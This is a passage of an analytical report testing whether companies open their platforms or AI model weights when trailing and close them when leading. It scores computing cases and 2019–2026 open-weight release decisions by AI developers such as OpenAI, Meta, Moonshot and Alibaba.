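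IBM had less to lose from a free operating system than its competitors did. Microsoft and Sun each had one system that ran across their machines, while IBM had several. Computerworld reported that Gerstner predicted a decline for companies selling proprietary operating systems and named Microsoft and Sun as examples. IBM could sell hardware and consulting to Linux users. It kept its mainframe operating system and main database closed, so its support for Linux mostly lowered the price of what its rivals sold and gave away little of its own software. Linux Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux* reported that IBM later committed a second $1 billion to Linux on its Power servers, so it evidently thought the earlier money was well spent.

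IBM's interests changed when it bought Red Hat, the leading seller of paid Linux, for $34 billion in 2019. Other groups had been using Red Hat's published code to make free, nearly identical versions of its main product. In June 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing that product's exact source code and gave it only to customers. Linux's licence entitles people who receive the program to its source code, so Red Hat couldn't withhold that code from customers too.

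### Android

Google bought a small company, Android, in 2005 and published the source code of its phone operating system in October 2008, as the first Android phone went on sale. Google dominated web search but had no share of the phone software market. Nokia's Symbian led that market, and Apple's iPhone was a year old. Google earned its money from advertising, so it could afford to let phone makers use Android for free. A rival that controlled people's phones might also have blocked Google's search engine. By 2011 Android was the best-selling smartphone system in the world.

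Google had always kept its own apps closed, including Maps, Gmail and the app store. After Android took the lead, Google closed more of the system. In 2011 it withheld the code for a tablet version for most of the year. From 2012 it put many new functions into Google Play Services, a closed program that Google updates directly. App developers came to rely on these functions for tasks such as finding a phone's location and delivering notifications. A phone maker that used only the open code had to write replacements or sell phones on which many apps didn't work properly. Amazon tried using only the open code for its Fire Phone in 2014 and gave up the following year.

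Google also used contracts to stop manufacturers that wanted its app store from selling phones running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over this and related terms, and a court later reduced the fine slightly.

At the end of March 2025, Google moved all Android development to its private systems. Before then, outsiders could watch some of the work as it happened. Google still publishes the code of finished versions under the same permissive licence it has used since 2008, so someone who checked only the licence would miss that it is now much harder to compete with Google using Android's code.

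### Databases and the cloud

The companies behind three popular databases restricted them for a different reason. MongoDB and Redis were released as open-source software in 2009, and Elasticsearch in 2010, in a market dominated by Oracle, IBM and Microsoft. Being free helped them spread quickly. But Redis and Elasticsearch started as individual programmers' projects, so their openness wasn't originally a company's strategy. The companies that grew up around the databases sold support, extra features and hosting.

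Cloud companies could sell hosting too, and the licences let them do so without paying. Amazon launched an Elasticsearch service in 2015. In October 2018 MongoDB switched to a licence that requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of all the software used to run that service. Few cloud companies would agree to that, so in practice they need a separate deal with MongoDB. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, adopted similar terms in 2021, and Redis did so in 2024.

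All three companies led their own type of database by the time they restricted their licences, so the challenger hypothesis could fit if they closed because they had won. But the rivals that worried them were much larger companies with far more cloud customers, and losing revenue to a host that pays nothing is a problem for both leaders and challengers. Several AI developers have responded to this problem in much the same way, with licences that charge large hosting firms.

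The restrictions didn't work equally well. Elastic and Redis had used permissive licences, so anyone could take the last open version and develop it separately, or fork it. Amazon forked Elasticsearch in 2021. In 2024 the Linux Foundation started a fork of Redis within days of the licence change, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Elastic then added the AGPL, an open-source licence, as an option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes. MongoDB had used the AGPL from the start. That may be why no cloud company produced a major fork of it, although Amazon built its own database that accepts many of the same commands.

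### Leaders that opened and challengers that stayed closed

Nokia decided to open Symbian while it led the smartphone market, contrary to the hypothesis. When it announced in June 2008 that it would buy the rest of Symbian and give the system away, Symbian ran on more than half of the smartphones being sold. Apple and Google had alarmed Nokia, but neither had yet taken much of the market. Nokia and its partners took until February 2010 to publish all the code, and by then many developers preferred the iPhone or Android. Samsung and Sony Ericsson abandoned Symbian later that year. In February 2011 Nokia chose Microsoft's Windows Phone as its main system, and in April it replaced Symbian's open licence with a restrictive one. Nokia would fit the hypothesis as a challenger in touchscreen phones, but that requires choosing a narrower market after seeing what Nokia did.

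RedMonk notes that manufacturers freely shared the source code of early mainframe operating systems with customers, because they were selling hardware and hadn't yet thought of selling the software separately. IBM, which led the mainframe market, began withholding the source code of its new mainframe software in 1983, when several companies were selling compatible machines. Less than two years earlier, it had published the specifications of the PC, in a market where it was new.

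Microsoft's release of .NET fits or contradicts the hypothesis depending on which market the analyst considers. .NET is a set of tools for writing and running programs, and Microsoft had officially supported it only on Windows. In November 2014 Microsoft began publishing the code of the server version and promised to make it run on Linux and Apple's computers. Windows ran on around nine in ten PCs, so on the desktop a dominant company was opening up, which contradicts the hypothesis, although Microsoft kept Windows closed. In cloud computing Microsoft was well behind Amazon, and many of the customers it wanted used Linux, which fits the hypothesis. The cloud is arguably the better market to use, since .NET's server version competed mainly for the programs that companies run in data centres, but an analyst in 2013 could reasonably have picked either.

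Apple has several times kept its products closed while challenging a market leader. When it launched the Macintosh in 1984, IBM was ahead in office computers, yet Apple kept the design and the operating system to itself. It didn't license other manufacturers to make compatible machines until 1995, and Steve Jobs ended the arrangement two years later. According to *The IBM PC*, by 1996 PC manufacturers had crushed the competition from Apple, Atari and Commodore, all of which sold proprietary machines. Despite this, Apple took the same closed approach with the iPhone in 2007, when it had no share of the phone market, and the iPhone became one of the most profitable products in history.

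### Twenty-one handheld computers

*Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) studied 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004, including many that few people now remember and that histories tend to leave out. Its main distinction is between giving outsiders access to a platform and giving up control of it. Among personal computers from 1977, Campbell-Kelly and colleagues describe Commodore's PET as a closed system that could not take a printer or disk drive, while Apple's more expensive Apple II accepted add-on boards from anyone. Apple gave other companies access, but it didn't let them make or redesign the Apple II.

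Boudreau estimated how quickly new devices appeared for each system under different policies. Giving independent hardware companies more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access they got and how the system's owner arranged it. When owners also gave up some control over the operating system, development sped up further, but this effect was roughly ten times smaller.

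The study measures the effects of openness, so it can't show whether challengers open more often than leaders. But it does weaken one argument for opening fully. If access alone brings most of the new products, a company can attract outside developers without giving up control, whether it is ahead or behind. *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (Boudreau, 2017) found that most of the successful platform owners in early mobile computing did roughly this, opening to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system. An AI developer that offers an API gives outside developers access but keeps the control it would lose by publishing the weights.

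The estimates apply to AI developers only to a limited extent. Owners chose their own policies, so it is difficult to separate the effect of openness from the conditions that led them to open. The number of new devices also measures activity rather than profit. Finally, making a handheld computer required a factory, whereas altering a downloaded model may require only rented processors, so giving up control of a model could produce more outside work than it did for handhelds.

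### Scoring the cases

In the table, a case is a hit if the company opened a product while trailing in that product's market, or closed one while leading. A miss is the reverse. A case is unclear if two reasonable measures of position disagree, the lead was changing hands, or the company opened someone else's product.

| Decision | Position in the product's market | What the company did | Score |
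|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframe software, 1960s | Leader | Shared source code with customers | Miss |
| IBM PC, 1981 | Newcomer | Published specifications | Hit |
| IBM mainframe software, 1983 | Leader | Began withholding source code | Hit |
| Apple Macintosh, 1984 | Behind IBM | Stayed closed | Miss |
| IBM PS/2, 1987 | Leader, losing share | Patented the new bus and charged for it | Hit |
| Internet Explorer, 1995 | Newcomer | Gave it away but kept the code closed | Miss |
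| Netscape, 1998 | Ahead in total use, behind among new users | Published source code | Unclear |
| IBM and Linux, 2000 | Varied by type of server | Backed a free system and kept its own closed | Unclear |
| Apple iPhone, 2007 | Newcomer | Stayed closed | Miss |
| Android, 2008 | Newcomer | Published source code | Hit |
| MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Redis, 2009–10 | Newcomers | Published source code | Hit |
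| Symbian, 2008–10 | Leader | Published source code | Miss |
| Symbian, 2011 | Losing the lead to Android | Ended the open licence | Unclear |
| Android, from 2012 | Leader | Moved functions into closed services | Hit |
| Microsoft .NET, 2014 | Ahead on desktops, behind in the cloud | Published source code | Unclear |
| MongoDB, Elastic and Redis, 2018–24 | Ahead in their niches, small beside cloud companies | Restricted licences | Unclear |
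| Red Hat, 2023 | Leader in paid Linux | Limited access to source code | Hit |
| Elastic and Redis, 2024–25 | As before | Added an open-source licence | Unclear |

The hypothesis correctly predicts seven of the twelve clear cases, the same number as guessing "closed" every time.

Neither score is good evidence about companies in general, because these are cases that historians and journalists found interesting. A company that has always been closed and stays closed rarely makes news. Including every such company would add hits where the company led its market, as Oracle did in databases, and misses where it trailed, as hundreds of forgotten software firms did. Most markets have one leader and many challengers, so a full count could well be less favourable to the hypothesis than the table. Successful openings are also more likely to be remembered. People remember Android partly because it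 won, while a small company that published its code in 2008 and shut down a year later has probably left little trace.

The time between opening and closing varied widely. Nokia ended Symbian's open licence 14 months after publishing the last of the code. IBM moved from the PC to the PS/2 in less than six years. MongoDB restricted its licence after nine years, Elastic after eleven and Redis after fifteen. Google began moving Android functions into Play Services after about four years but took more than sixteen to make development private, so the figure for Android depends on what counts as closing. Averaging these figures would understate how long openings last because it would leave out those that haven't ended, such as Netscape's code, which has been open for 28 years, and the server version of .NET, which has been open for 12.

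## Do AI releases from 2019 to 2026 fit the pattern?

AI allows a fairer test than the computing cases because it has few enough leading developers to check most of them, including those that have never released the weights of a flagship model.

Here a flagship is the strongest general language model a developer offers customers. It counts as open if anyone can download its weights within 60 days of its announcement, whatever the licence. A developer is close to the frontier if the best models reached its flagship's level no more than three months earlier, and behind if they reached it before that. Hits and misses mean the same as in the computing cases, and developers close to the frontier count as leaders. No single index covers all eight years, so the older models' ranks come from comparisons made at the time.

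### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Researchers used to publish weights routinely. RedMonk cites AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and OpenAI's GPT-1 from 2018. OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote more convincing text than any earlier model. It first published only a small version, citing the risk of spam and abusive text, and posted the full model nine months later. Because the delay exceeded the 60-day limit, this counts as a leader staying closed, which is a hit. But OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so the hit is weak evidence for the economic argument.

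The argument fits GPT-3 better. OpenAI launched it in 2020 as a paid service and has kept every flagship closed since, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, while staying at or near the frontier. In August 2025 it released the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss, under a permissive licence. Two days later it launched its flagship, GPT-5, without releasing its weights.

Google published the weights of T5 in October 2019, when T5 led the main tests of language understanding, which doesn't fit the pattern. It kept PaLM closed in 2022, when it was again ahead, and PaLM 2 in May 2023, after GPT-4 had overtaken it. Its Gemini flagships have all been closed too, although they haven't always led. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Google had fallen behind Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By October, Gemini 4 Argon scored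 53 out of 100 on the index, close to the leader's 58.

Anthropic launched its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day as the clearly stronger GPT-4. It has kept the weights of every Claude model closed, including the first. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the field, so Anthropic looks like a typical incumbent, but it adopted this policy as a challenger. An analyst who looked only at 2026 would wrongly attribute the policy to Anthropic's lead.

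### Meta's reversals

Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them about a week later. In July, Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission. Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4. Meta's competitive position is harder to judge for Llama 3.1, released a year later, because the largest version matched the best closed models on many tasks, but not all, in Meta's own tests.

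Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model it had announced in that family. Meta then rebuilt its AI division and launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. According to RedMonk, the company described the model as "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so under the hypothesis it should have published the weights.

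Meta changed course again in August, when it announced Muse Glimmer, a small model under a permissive licence. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Meta also promised to post the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a public letter that companies should distribute powerful AI widely instead of concentrating it in a few laboratories.

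Meta posted the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. But the model was no longer Meta's flagship. Three days before posting the weights, Meta had launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which customers can use only through Meta's services. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares them with Muse Spark 1.3, so the model with published weights was at least two steps behind Meta's best.

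Muse Spark 1.2 also missed the 60-day limit, because at least 63 days passed between its announcement and the release of its weights. A 90-day limit would probably make it a hit, but changing the limit after seeing the result would defeat the limit's purpose.

Muse Wonder's competitive position is disputed. Meta claims the best results on several tests of AI agents, while AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the launch as part of an expensive attempt to catch up.

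### xAI, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Amazon

Elon Musk's company xAI releases the weights of its older models. It launched Grok-1 in November 2023, when it was behind its competitors, and released the weights four months later. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4, which briefly led the Intelligence Index and stayed closed. According to 吕, xAI planned to keep Grok 4.6 and 4.7 closed at launch too, though people in the industry expected it to release the weights of 4.6 after several newer versions had come out. This policy costs a developer little, because few customers will pay for a model it has already replaced.

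Mistral has changed its release policy more often than any other developer. It released Mixtral's weights under a permissive licence in December 2023, then sold Mistral Large only as a service two months later. In July 2024 it let people download Large 2 for research but charged for commercial use. It withheld the weights of Medium 3, its best model in May 2025, then released those of Large 3 that December and Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral was behind the frontier throughout, so its rank can't explain any of the four changes.

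Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its model Inkling in 2026. RedMonk names Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron as rare exceptions to Chinese dominance among the largest and best open-weight models. The strongest American models were all closed, so Inkling was behind the frontier and counts as a hit. Amazon has a miss for keeping its Nova models closed in 2024 and a hit for publishing Ergo in 2026, because it was behind both times.

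### DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax

DeepSeek is the challenger that best fits the hypothesis. It released the weights of V2 in May 2024, V3 that December and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a similar model. It was still releasing its flagship's weights in August 2026, when it finished V4 Pro. According to 吕, V4 Pro came within 0.1 points of first place on one test of computer tasks, but an earlier version was well behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index.

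DeepSeek has also kept its model weights open while charging more. In August 2026 it raised V4 Pro's peak price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens (pieces of text). If the increase brings in more model revenue, the earlier worked example implies that DeepSeek would face pressure to close its weights.

Zhipu offered its 2024 flagship, GLM-4, only as a service, although it published the weights of smaller models. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and then those of GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Zhipu was behind the frontier before and after this change. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also kept its 2024 models closed. It began publishing its flagships' weights in January 2025, a few days before R1 came out, so it can't have been copying R1's success.

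MiniMax launched its newest flagship, M4, on 3 December 2026 without the weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* says the company intends to publish them after safety evaluations that it hopes to finish within weeks. It has until 1 February 2027 to meet the 60-day limit. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis currently classifies M4 as closed. M4 scores 47 points on the December version of the Intelligence Index, the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, that level was about three months behind the frontier. MiniMax was still releasing open weights in October, when it published a smaller model, M3.1 Flash.

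### Moonshot tightens its terms

Moonshot kept its best models closed until July 2025, when it released the weights of Kimi K2. The licence was almost permissive, with the main extra condition that very large products had to display the model's name.

A year later, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Intelligence Index when it was announced. Scaling01 estimated that K3 was about six weeks behind the frontier on that index, but more than five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Intelligence Index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 did well. The Epoch index is an estimate of general ability based on all of a model's test results and the estimated difficulty of each test. K3 did poorly on difficult mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Because the two indexes place K3 at such different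 distances from the frontier, its score is unclear.

K3 came with a stricter licence. 吕 explains that a company selling access to the model as a service must sign a separate contract with Moonshot once its total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot can then ask for a share of up to 30%, negotiated case by case. K3 also kept a naming rule, which Lambert says applies to products with more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

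This could be an early sign of a company becoming less open as it succeeds. Moonshot was well behind the leading American models with K2 and asked for little in return. Once it had a model that customers might choose over those models, it demanded a share of what other hosts earned from it. Hosts can earn more from a popular model, so Moonshot had more revenue to protect.

Much weaker models have similar licence terms, which counts against this reading. MiniMax's M3 licence also has a $20 million threshold, but M3 scores 19 on the index version that gives K3.1 Pro 47. MongoDB and other database companies also restricted hosting, although they weren't ahead of the cloud companies they feared. A developer may therefore want such a clause as soon as other firms can profit from its model, whether the developer is ahead or behind.

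Moonshot moved even closer to the frontier in October. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. This is one of the clearest exceptions to the pattern, since a developer in second place released the weights of its best model. But Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before the release, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

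### Alibaba opens, then closes

Alibaba started from the opposite policy, publishing many smaller Qwen models but keeping its strongest, which it calls Max, closed. On 13 August 2026 it published a Max model for the first time, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max.

Market reports said that Alibaba planned to copy Moonshot's $20 million threshold and revenue sharing, though 吕 noted that Alibaba hadn't confirmed this. Alibaba's licence did restrict commercial use. By August, after Moonshot had tightened its terms and Alibaba had loosened its own, both companies let anyone download their flagship model but required some large businesses to negotiate. An analyst who treated a revenue threshold as evidence that a developer was becoming less open would have been wrong about Alibaba.

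Alibaba's new policy lasted for one flagship. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company has since gone back to publishing small models, releasing the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen4 under a permissive licence on 4 December (钛媒体, *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*).

Catching up probably does not explain why Alibaba withheld its model weights, because Qwen4-Max still looks behind overall. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and K3.1 Pro at 67.2. On FrontierCode, a programming test, it scored 26, while *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026) gives 48.8 for Claude Fable 5.2. It did score 75.7 on DeepSWE, just ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2.

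Moonshot's decision that month also makes rank an unlikely explanation for Alibaba's. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days before Alibaba withheld those of Qwen4-Max. If reaching the frontier makes Chinese developers withhold weights, Moonshot had at least as much reason to do so as Alibaba.

### The score

The table groups consecutive flagship models from the same developer when their competitive position and release terms stayed the same. Counting every Claude and GPT model separately would add many cases that fit the pattern but little evidence for it.

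| Developer | Hits | Misses | Unclear or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, 2019 (ahead, closed); GPT-3 to GPT-6.2, 2020–26 (ahead or close, closed) | | |
| Google | PaLM, 2022 (ahead, closed); Gemini 4, 2026 (close, closed) | T5, 2019 (ahead, open); PaLM 2, 2023 (behind, closed) | |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Fable 5.2, 2024–26 (ahead or close, closed) | First Claude, 2023 (behind, closed) | |
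| Meta | Llama 2, 2023 (behind, open); Llama 4, 2025 (behind, open) | Muse Spark, April 2026 (behind, closed); Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 (behind, opened late) | Llama 3.1, 2024 (rank disputed, open); Muse Wonder, October 2026 (rank disputed, closed) |
| xAI | Grok 4, 2025 (ahead, closed) | Grok-1, 2023 (behind, opened late) | |
| Mistral | Mixtral, 2023 (behind, open); Large 2, 2024 (behind, open); Large 3 and 4, 2025–26 (behind, open) | Large, 2024 (behind, closed); Medium 3, 2025 (behind, closed) | |
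| Thinking Machines | Inkling, 2026 (behind, open) | | |
| Amazon | Ergo, 2026 (behind, open) | Nova, 2024 (behind, closed) | |
| DeepSeek | V2 to V4 Pro, 2024–26 (behind, open) | | |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3, 2025–26 (behind, open) | GLM-4, 2024 (behind, closed) | |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 to M3, 2025–26 (behind, open) | Models of 2024 (behind, closed) | M4, December 2026 (weights promised) |
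| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 2025 (behind, open) | Models before K2 (behind, closed); K3.1 Pro, 2026 (close, open) | K3, 2026 (rank disputed, open) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 (behind, open) | Earlier Max models (behind, closed); Qwen4-Max, 2026 (behind, closed) | |
| ByteDance | | Doubao models (behind, closed) | |

The hypothesis correctly predicts 18 of the 34 clear cases. Guessing "closed" every time would have been right in 20, so the hypothesis does slightly worse than a guess that ignores competitive position.

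Developers that were ahead or close kept their flagship models closed in six of eight cases, which fits the hypothesis. Those that were behind opened theirs in only 12 of 26. Being near the frontier is therefore a fairly good sign that a developer will stay closed, but knowing that a developer is behind is little help in predicting what it will do.

The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. If competitive position had no effect and all 34 cases were independent, a gap at least this wide in the predicted direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. The cases aren't independent, because several come from the same company and developers watch one another, so the evidence is weaker than that probability implies.

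### Developers that are behind and stay closed

Meta's decision in April 2026 is hard to reconcile with the challenger hypothesis, even using another measure of position. Meta trailed in capability and earned very little from selling models, so it was a challenger by both measures. It was an incumbent in social media, but that was also true when it published Llama. 吕 suggests that Meta stopped releasing weights while the American leaders were pulling away and resumed once Chinese open-weight models were catching up. That may describe the timing correctly, but under that hypothesis a company that falls further behind has more reason to publish.

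Meta's behaviour in October fits the economic models more easily. Meta had just begun to earn money from subscriptions to its personal agent, Muse, and it released the weights of an older model while withholding those of the new models that would serve subscribers. Growth in model revenue may therefore predict Meta's decisions to withhold weights better than capability does. However, one company over a few months is weak evidence, and Meta had already withheld Muse Spark's weights before it earned this revenue.

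ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has kept the flagship models behind its chatbot Doubao closed, although it released the weights of a 36-billion-parameter model in August 2025. Its models have trailed the best American ones throughout, so ByteDance doesn't fit the pattern if competitive position is measured by capability. It could fit if position is measured by users in China, where Doubao was a market leader. But DeepSeek then wouldn't fit, because it kept releasing weights after its app overtook Doubao there in early 2025.

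Worldwide traffic creates a similar difficulty. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese models had led weekly use on OpenRouter for 29 consecutive weeks by mid-November. By that measure, Chinese developers as a group are incumbents, yet most of them release the weights of their flagship models. However, their openness probably brought in part of the traffic.

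Anthropic and Google in 2023, Amazon in 2024, and xAI also kept their model weights closed while they were behind. The economic models allow for this, since a start-up with rich investors and no other product may prefer to sell access to its model and hope to catch up.

### Predicting who opens and when they switch

Forecasters can predict well whether a developer will release the weights of its next flagship model, without any theory of competition, by assuming it will repeat its last decision. This rule would have been right about every flagship from Anthropic, DeepSeek and ByteDance, and every OpenAI flagship since GPT-3. It fails only when a company changes its policy, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

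The cases in the table include twelve changes of policy. Five went from open to closed: Google with PaLM, Meta with Muse Spark, Alibaba with Qwen4-Max, and Mistral twice. None of these companies had just moved from behind to the frontier, which the hypothesis would require for such a change. Google was ahead before and after its change, and the others were behind before and after theirs.

The other seven changes went from closed to open. Mistral made two of them, and Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon made one each. All of these companies were behind before and after, so their rank can't explain why they opened when they did.

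The date a case began is more informative. Among developers that were behind, five of the fifteen cases that began before R1's release in January 2025 were open, compared with seven of the eleven that began later. Other companies may have learned from R1 that publishing a flagship model's weights could win them attention and users, although some, such as MiniMax, were already moving that way. The trend may not continue, since Alibaba has returned to closed flagships.

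Rank could still matter if challengers release weights only when a rival's free model has already cut the value of keeping their own closed, as in the economic models. Zhipu and Moonshot fit that account, but Alibaba's reversal doesn't, because it withheld Qwen4-Max's weights less than two weeks after a strong rival had published its own.

### What so few developers can establish

RedMonk's count of 96 models, about half of them open, can't show whether challengers open more often than leaders. It counts models rather than decisions about flagships, so it includes both Google's open Gemma and its closed Gemini. It also dates from September 2026, before Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max.

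The table covers only fourteen developers, and a few of them made most of the twelve changes. Mistral alone made four. Nearly all the Chinese companies release the weights of their flagship models and most of the leading American ones don't, so nationality, funding and access to chips could also explain the pattern, and fourteen companies are too few to separate their effects from that of rank.

The cases from 2019 to 2026 are enough to reject the strictest versions of the hypothesis. Challengers don't always release their weights, and ByteDance and the early Anthropic didn't. Companies also don't always stop releasing weights when they get near the frontier, since Moonshot released those of a model that only one other could beat. A forecast that gave a probability near 100% to either challengers releasing weights or companies near the frontier withholding them would have been wrong.

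The hypothesis's central prediction is that an open developer will stop releasing its weights once it takes the lead. This remains almost untested, because no developer that releases its flagships' weights has held a clear overall lead since 2020. Moonshot has come closest. If its next flagship moves it from second place to first, its decision about the weights will be better evidence than most of the cases so far.

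## What besides rank explains who releases?

Zhipu was behind the frontier when it kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and still behind when it released a flagship's weights in 2025, so rank can't explain the change. People at AI companies give other reasons for releasing or withholding weights, including customers' distrust of Chinese services, a shortage of computing power and the hope of selling other products. Each reason leads to a different prediction about which developers will release weights next.

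### Customers who won't use a Chinese API

Zhipu's product director, Zixuan Li, explained the company's policy on the ChinaTalk podcast in November 2025. He said a Chinese company has to publish its weights to win American users because "people just don't accept your API" (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*). These users want their data stored in the United States, so a company that would never send data to Zhipu may still download its model or use it through an American host. Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers, said he couldn't sign up for such an API at work, although he used the outputs of several Chinese models to train his own.

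If distrust is the main reason, Chinese developers should release weights when they want foreign customers and have less reason to release them when they sell mainly at home. ByteDance fits this pattern, since its closed chatbot Doubao had nearly 200 million daily users by March 2026, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Zhipu's timing fits too, since Li recalled that the company was focused on a chatbot for the Chinese market when he joined.

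Chinese developers may also lose less domestic revenue by releasing weights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes weak revenue from running AI models in China, except for video generation, which customers do pay for. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies should be less willing to release the weights of their video models than those of their language models.

### Fame and recruitment

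Li said Zhipu had learned from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He said a developer has to "expand the cake" before taking a bite of it. Fame in the United States also helps in China, because Chinese technology journalists follow what American researchers and executives talk about.

Publishing may also help with recruitment, though the evidence is indirect. Li said employers look at applicants' papers and public code, and that the PhD students working on GLM treat it as their greatest achievement. Published weights let other researchers see what they made. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes open releases as a way for researchers at Chinese companies to gain credibility abroad. It adds that successful open models put pressure on rivals. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published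 its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models.

Reputation is hard to separate from rank because companies that trail are usually less well known. Their predictions differ when a company becomes famous without catching up. It then has less to gain from releasing weights, so it may keep its models closed while it is still behind. Mistral's decision to keep Large closed in 2024, two months after Mixtral brought it wide attention, would fit this explanation.

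### Too few computers

A developer that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses few sales by letting other companies host it. Many Chinese developers are in this position. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* (Liu and Osawa) reports that Zhipu considered designing its own chip because American export controls and demand for GLM had left it short of computers.

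This explanation predicts that developers will publish while demand exceeds their capacity and become less willing once they have enough chips. Zhipu's latest model, GLM-5.4, counts against it. Willison found in November 2026 that the model was available only to subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan, not through its regular API, and that Zhipu hadn't yet posted the weights. A company that wanted others to take over hosting would have posted them at once. A shortage of computers is also unlikely to be why Amazon, which has a cloud business, published Ergo.

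Openness seems to attract fewer users to better models, and Jamison and Yu think this may be because large models are difficult to run. They estimate the effect of openness on adoption at 6.45 − 14.92*q*, where *q* is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is positive for the median model, which has a quality of 0.17, but negative above about 0.43. The strongest model in their data scored 0.575.

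### Selling something else

Companies with a complementary business should be the most willing to release model weights. Nvidia, a chipmaker, fits this best, while Meta and Google fit less well. RedMonk points out that both can pay for AI development out of their advertising profits, but those profits only help them afford a release and don't give them a reason to make one.

Alibaba's cloud business gives it a clearer motive to release weights. Early in 2026, its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in remarks published by Alibaba Cloud that Qwen was open but the company earned money because people were "training, developing and running inference for their models" on its computers. He contrasted Alibaba with companies that only develop models and struggle to earn money from open ones.

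Others at Alibaba doubted that the strategy was working. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and management, which put more emphasis on API revenue. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a prominent supporter of openness, resigned in March. According to the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, senior managers had been pressing Lin about the cost of training open models, especially after three smaller Chinese rivals released models that were better at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the newspaper that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business", which contradicts Tsai.

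Both could be partly right. Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out processors, and some organisations that adopted Qwen later bought its cloud services. But someone who downloads Qwen can rent processors from any company, and Cheng notes that the financial value of openness is hard to measure. Among the open model families from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, Jamison and Yu found that only Alibaba's Qwen had short-term gains from openness that they could distinguish from zero. This supports Tsai, although the estimate doesn't show that the gains came from cloud services.

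Free models also used computers that Alibaba could have rented out. At an emergency meeting after Lin's resignation, employees asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba while its own model teams went short. AI agents were making it more attractive to charge for the models themselves, because an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) reports that Alibaba set a target of $100 billion in cloud and AI revenue within five years.

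### Conviction and investors

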